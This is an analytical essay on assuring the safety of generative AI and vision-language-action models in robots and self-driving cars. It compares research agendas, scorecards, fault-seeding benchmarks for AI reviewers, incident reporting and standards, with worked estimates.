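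Researchers disagree about whether to pursue formal proofs about neural networks. The National Academies want research that extends formal verification to larger networks, but say existing methods cannot give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which VLAs are usually built. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report that experts at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, thought formal models of neural networks were unlikely ever to become feasible and preferred to verify monitors and other safeguards around the network. Verifying these safeguards seems the better approach for machines that companies want to sell in the next few years.

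### Fraunhofer's economic safety gap

Kreutz and colleagues start from the cost of safety work. They use the term "economic safety gap" for the difference between the machines companies can build and those they can show to be safe. Their example is a fast robot that works without a fence. The hardware and software exist, but established standards often do not fit, so the robot needs a customised risk assessment, which in many cases only large companies can afford.

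Kreutz and colleagues see three possible responses: slowing development, accepting weaker safety concepts or speeding up safety work. They consider only the last acceptable, because slowing down wastes economic potential and weaker safety harms the people who operate the machines. Fraunhofer IKS's *Generative AI as a gap filler* names analysing hazards, deriving safety requirements and planning tests as tasks for an AI assistant.

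The expected saving, from months to weeks, would require AI to speed up nearly all of the work. If AI makes a share a of the work k times faster, the total time T becomes

T × (1 − a + a/k)

If safety assurance takes six months and AI does 40% of it four times faster, the total falls to 4.2 months. Even if that 40% took no time, the rest would still take 3.6 months.

The argument also combines two different problems. Some machines stay off the market because a known analysis costs too much, and a good assistant could help with that. Others stay off because nobody knows how to show that they are safe. Finishing a hazard analysis in a day instead of a month does not reduce the 272 million miles a fleet needs to drive without a death. Slowing down is therefore still a reasonable response for a VLA without an adequate guard, even if engineers automate other parts of the work.

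Fraunhofer's proposal to share data is more widely useful. Companies keep their safety analyses confidential, and none has enough of them to train a specialised model. Kreutz and colleagues argue that safety is becoming a basic requirement rather than a competitive advantage, which would make sharing easier. Fraunhofer's *Closing the Economic Safety Gap with Generative AI* also suggests that industries cooperate on standard models for safety work.

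### Safety scorecards

Jabbour and Janapa Reddi want to tell buyers, regulators and the public where a machine uses generative AI and how risky each use is. Their scorecard has an entry for every generative component. They give an example for a car, using a risk scale from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons:

| Component | Risk | Most critical problem | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that personalises the ride | Low | Computing resources | Affects comfort, not safe operation |
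| Language model that explains the car's actions | Low | Invented statements | Does not affect control |
| Language model that detects unusual objects | High | Speed | A late answer could lead to a crash |
| Diffusion model that plans the path | Moderate to high | No formal guarantees | Limited guarantees of robustness |

A reader can quickly see that a car contains four generative components, which few buyers would otherwise know. The grades are less reliable. The first component adapts the driving to a passenger's instructions, which can be dangerous in some situations. It is also unclear why a planner that can steer into oncoming traffic gets a lower grade than the detector.

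A standards body could test such grades by having two people rate the same components separately. Suppose the scale has two levels, both raters call 80% of the components low-risk, and they agree on 80% of all components. They would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

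Perfect agreement gives 1. A scorecard with a kappa of 0.38 would depend too much on who filled it in.

### How much of the safety work to automate

The agendas overlap in calling for evidence about whole machines, not just models. The National Academies call this "application-centric" evaluation, and the experts at Dagstuhl wanted to tie metrics to safety requirements instead of components. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025), which describes a workshop where regulators and assurance bodies spoke, calls for a mixture of simulation, physical tests and trials in real surroundings. A University of Pennsylvania workshop, described in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), led to an agenda for new theory, methods and tools.

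The sharpest disagreement is over using AI as a development tool. Bucaioni and colleagues want a formal justification for every automated step. Kreutz and colleagues would let a model write the first draft of a hazard analysis, which an engineer would then improve over several rounds and always verify. They advise against generating a complete solution at once, because people then stop thinking the problem through. Di Miscio and Saracino of NVIDIA go further with a "Human-over-AI-over-AI" arrangement, in which some models generate the work, others review it, and people govern both.

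The disagreement matters most for hazard analysis, where no later test exposes the errors. NVIDIA's arrangement is the most vulnerable to mistakes that models share. Settling the dispute requires measuring how many errors get past the people and models together, which researchers can do.

Nobody can approve an emergency stop that has to begin within half a second, so human control inside the machine has to mean deciding the stop's limits beforehand and reviewing how it performs. The National Academies write that safety-critical systems should generally meet requirements without human intervention, and that makers should demonstrate this before deployment. Researchers at the University of York warn against letting generative AI turn spoken instructions into a car's movements before there has been much more laboratory research, along with new standards and specialised safety analyses. XPeng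 plans to start pilot operations with VLA-driven robotaxis in 2026, which leaves little time for that work.

The groups also differ on what counts as safety. The National Academies limit the word to physical harm and exclude fairness and privacy from their study, while Bucaioni and colleagues want such concerns built in. Even so, the National Academies recommend wider use of ethics boards like those that must approve research on human subjects. Such a board could represent pedestrians who never agreed to join a robotaxi trial, which would also serve the human-first principle.

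### Deliverables and how to measure them

Each deliverable in the table has a measurement that could show it does not work. A proposal such as "transparent pipelines" cannot be tested this way because nobody has said what would count as failure.

| Deliverable | Measurement of success | Who has to act | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of seeded faults for AI reviewers | Fewer severe faults get past engineers with the tool than without it | Universities, tool vendors, makers | Real faults from safety projects |
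| Shared record of incidents and near misses | The share of incidents that repeat a published cause falls each year | Regulators, makers | Near misses and mileage from most companies |
| Published full safety case for a VLA-driven machine | Outside teams find few new flaws and reach the same verdict | A maker, a university, assessors | Training data of purchased models, failure rates of guards |
| Driving test with random, secret scenes | Cars with better results have fewer incidents on the road | Regulators, test sites | Incident rates for each software version |
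| Change plan for one new robot skill | Secret tests find no new danger in the old skills | A robot maker, a notified body | Test results from before and after updates |
| Scorecard with fixed grading rules | Independent raters give the same grades | Standards bodies | Failure rates of components |
| Traceability audit | The named person can explain nearly every sampled decision | Makers, assessors | Records of model versions and prompts |
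| Public ethics case for one city | Residents' groups can reproduce the operator's figures | City authority, operator, residents | Risks and waiting times for each group |

Suppose researchers plant 300 faults in a set of requirements, and an AI review tool finds 270. Engineers working without the tool find 240, including 24 of the 30 it misses. When they use the tool, they confirm its 270 findings but check everything else less carefully, and find only 12 of the other 30. The tool still raises the total from 240 to 282, even though the engineers overtrust it.

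The result could be reversed for severe faults. If all 20 faults that could kill somebody are among the 30 that the tool misses, engineers might find 16 of them without the tool but only 8 with it. The benchmark therefore has to report severe faults separately. Its organisers should keep some faults secret, since models could otherwise learn them from the published set. They should also include real faults that companies discovered late, because researchers tend to plant faults that are easy to describe. The 3,000 industrial hazard analyses collected for *SAFARI* show that researchers can obtain such material.

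The National Academies propose an independent, publicly funded body that would receive reports of crashes and near misses, analyse the causes and publish the results, as already happens in aviation. Experts would use the reports to update and randomise the test scenarios, and manufacturers would have to fix known causes in machines already in use. For example, if one company's cars drove into standing water, the next test for all companies would include a flooded street.

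The proposal covers incidents caused by a system misinterpreting its surroundings. This condition is too narrow, because a company would have to know the cause of an incident before it could tell whether to report it. Waymo's recall report on closed lanes, for example, did not establish the cause. Regulators should define reportable events by what happened, such as entering a closed lane, and ask about causes later.

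A random driving test would need both a track and a simulator, because no track can provide every combination of weather, light and traffic. The National Academies would use the track partly to check the simulator. A simulated radar, for example, should show the same ghost objects that reflections produce in a real one.

The first published safety case should probably cover the factory robot, since most of the safety argument can rest on a scanner and the maker has less to keep confidential. Troubitsyna and colleagues identify the lack of a standard structure for safety cases as a practical obstacle. Some researchers treat safety cases as models that software can evaluate after every update, while others treat them as texts that explain a risk to people. A published example would let both groups try their methods on the same case.

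Two outside teams could also estimate how many flaws remain. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If both find the obvious flaws and overlook the same difficult ones, more than four remain.

### Where to start

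Bucaioni and colleagues call their agenda "actionable", but their paper includes no metrics, budget or order of priority. In its defence, a five-page vision paper is meant to point out a direction, and the much longer National Academies study does not rank its ten gaps either.

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, from the New Lines Institute think tank, names the American agencies that should act and proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Such systems may be easier to check, but the plan would commit its whole budget to them while companies are already building cars around a different technology.

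Shared incident data should come first because they show which faults to plant and which scenes to test, and because regulators already collect some of them. The benchmark for AI reviewers should come next because engineers already use these tools. Proofs for models with billions of parameters deserve long-term research funding, but no approval in the next few years should depend on them.

### People as a bottleneck

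Keeping a person in every step may be impossible. No company will pay engineers to compare every pair of DriveOS requirements by hand, so a strict reading of the human responsibility principle would leave most contradictions between requirements undiscovered, which is hardly safer.

People can stay in control without checking everything if they check more where errors are more dangerous. Suppose a model generates 10,000 test scenarios, and engineers examine 300 at random without finding a mistake. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, which still allows up to 100 faulty scenarios. That may be acceptable for extra tests, where a bad scenario mostly wastes time. The same error rate would be far too high for changes to brake code, so a person or a strong test has to check every change.

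### Standards and model generations

Standards bodies work more slowly than AI developers. The group writing the TS 22440 series formed in late 2023 and has not finished it, while major new models appear every few months. The National Academies' study describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Its remark that language models were not yet ready for safety-critical applications predates the latest vision-language-action models for driving, but its reasons, poor explanations and poor traceability, still apply.

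Much of a standard does not need to change when the models do. The formula for the distance a robot must keep from people depends on speeds and stopping times, and a requirement for secret tests applies to any model. Committees can put such rules in the standard and put test scenes and lists of known weaknesses in guidance that they update every few months.

The National Academies suggest using guidance documents and regulatory sandboxes until a standard is ready. In a sandbox, companies try new systems under an authority's supervision. A company could test a change plan for the factory robot this way, with a scanner protecting the workers throughout. The authority should publish the failures as well as the successes, so that other factories don't have to rediscover them.
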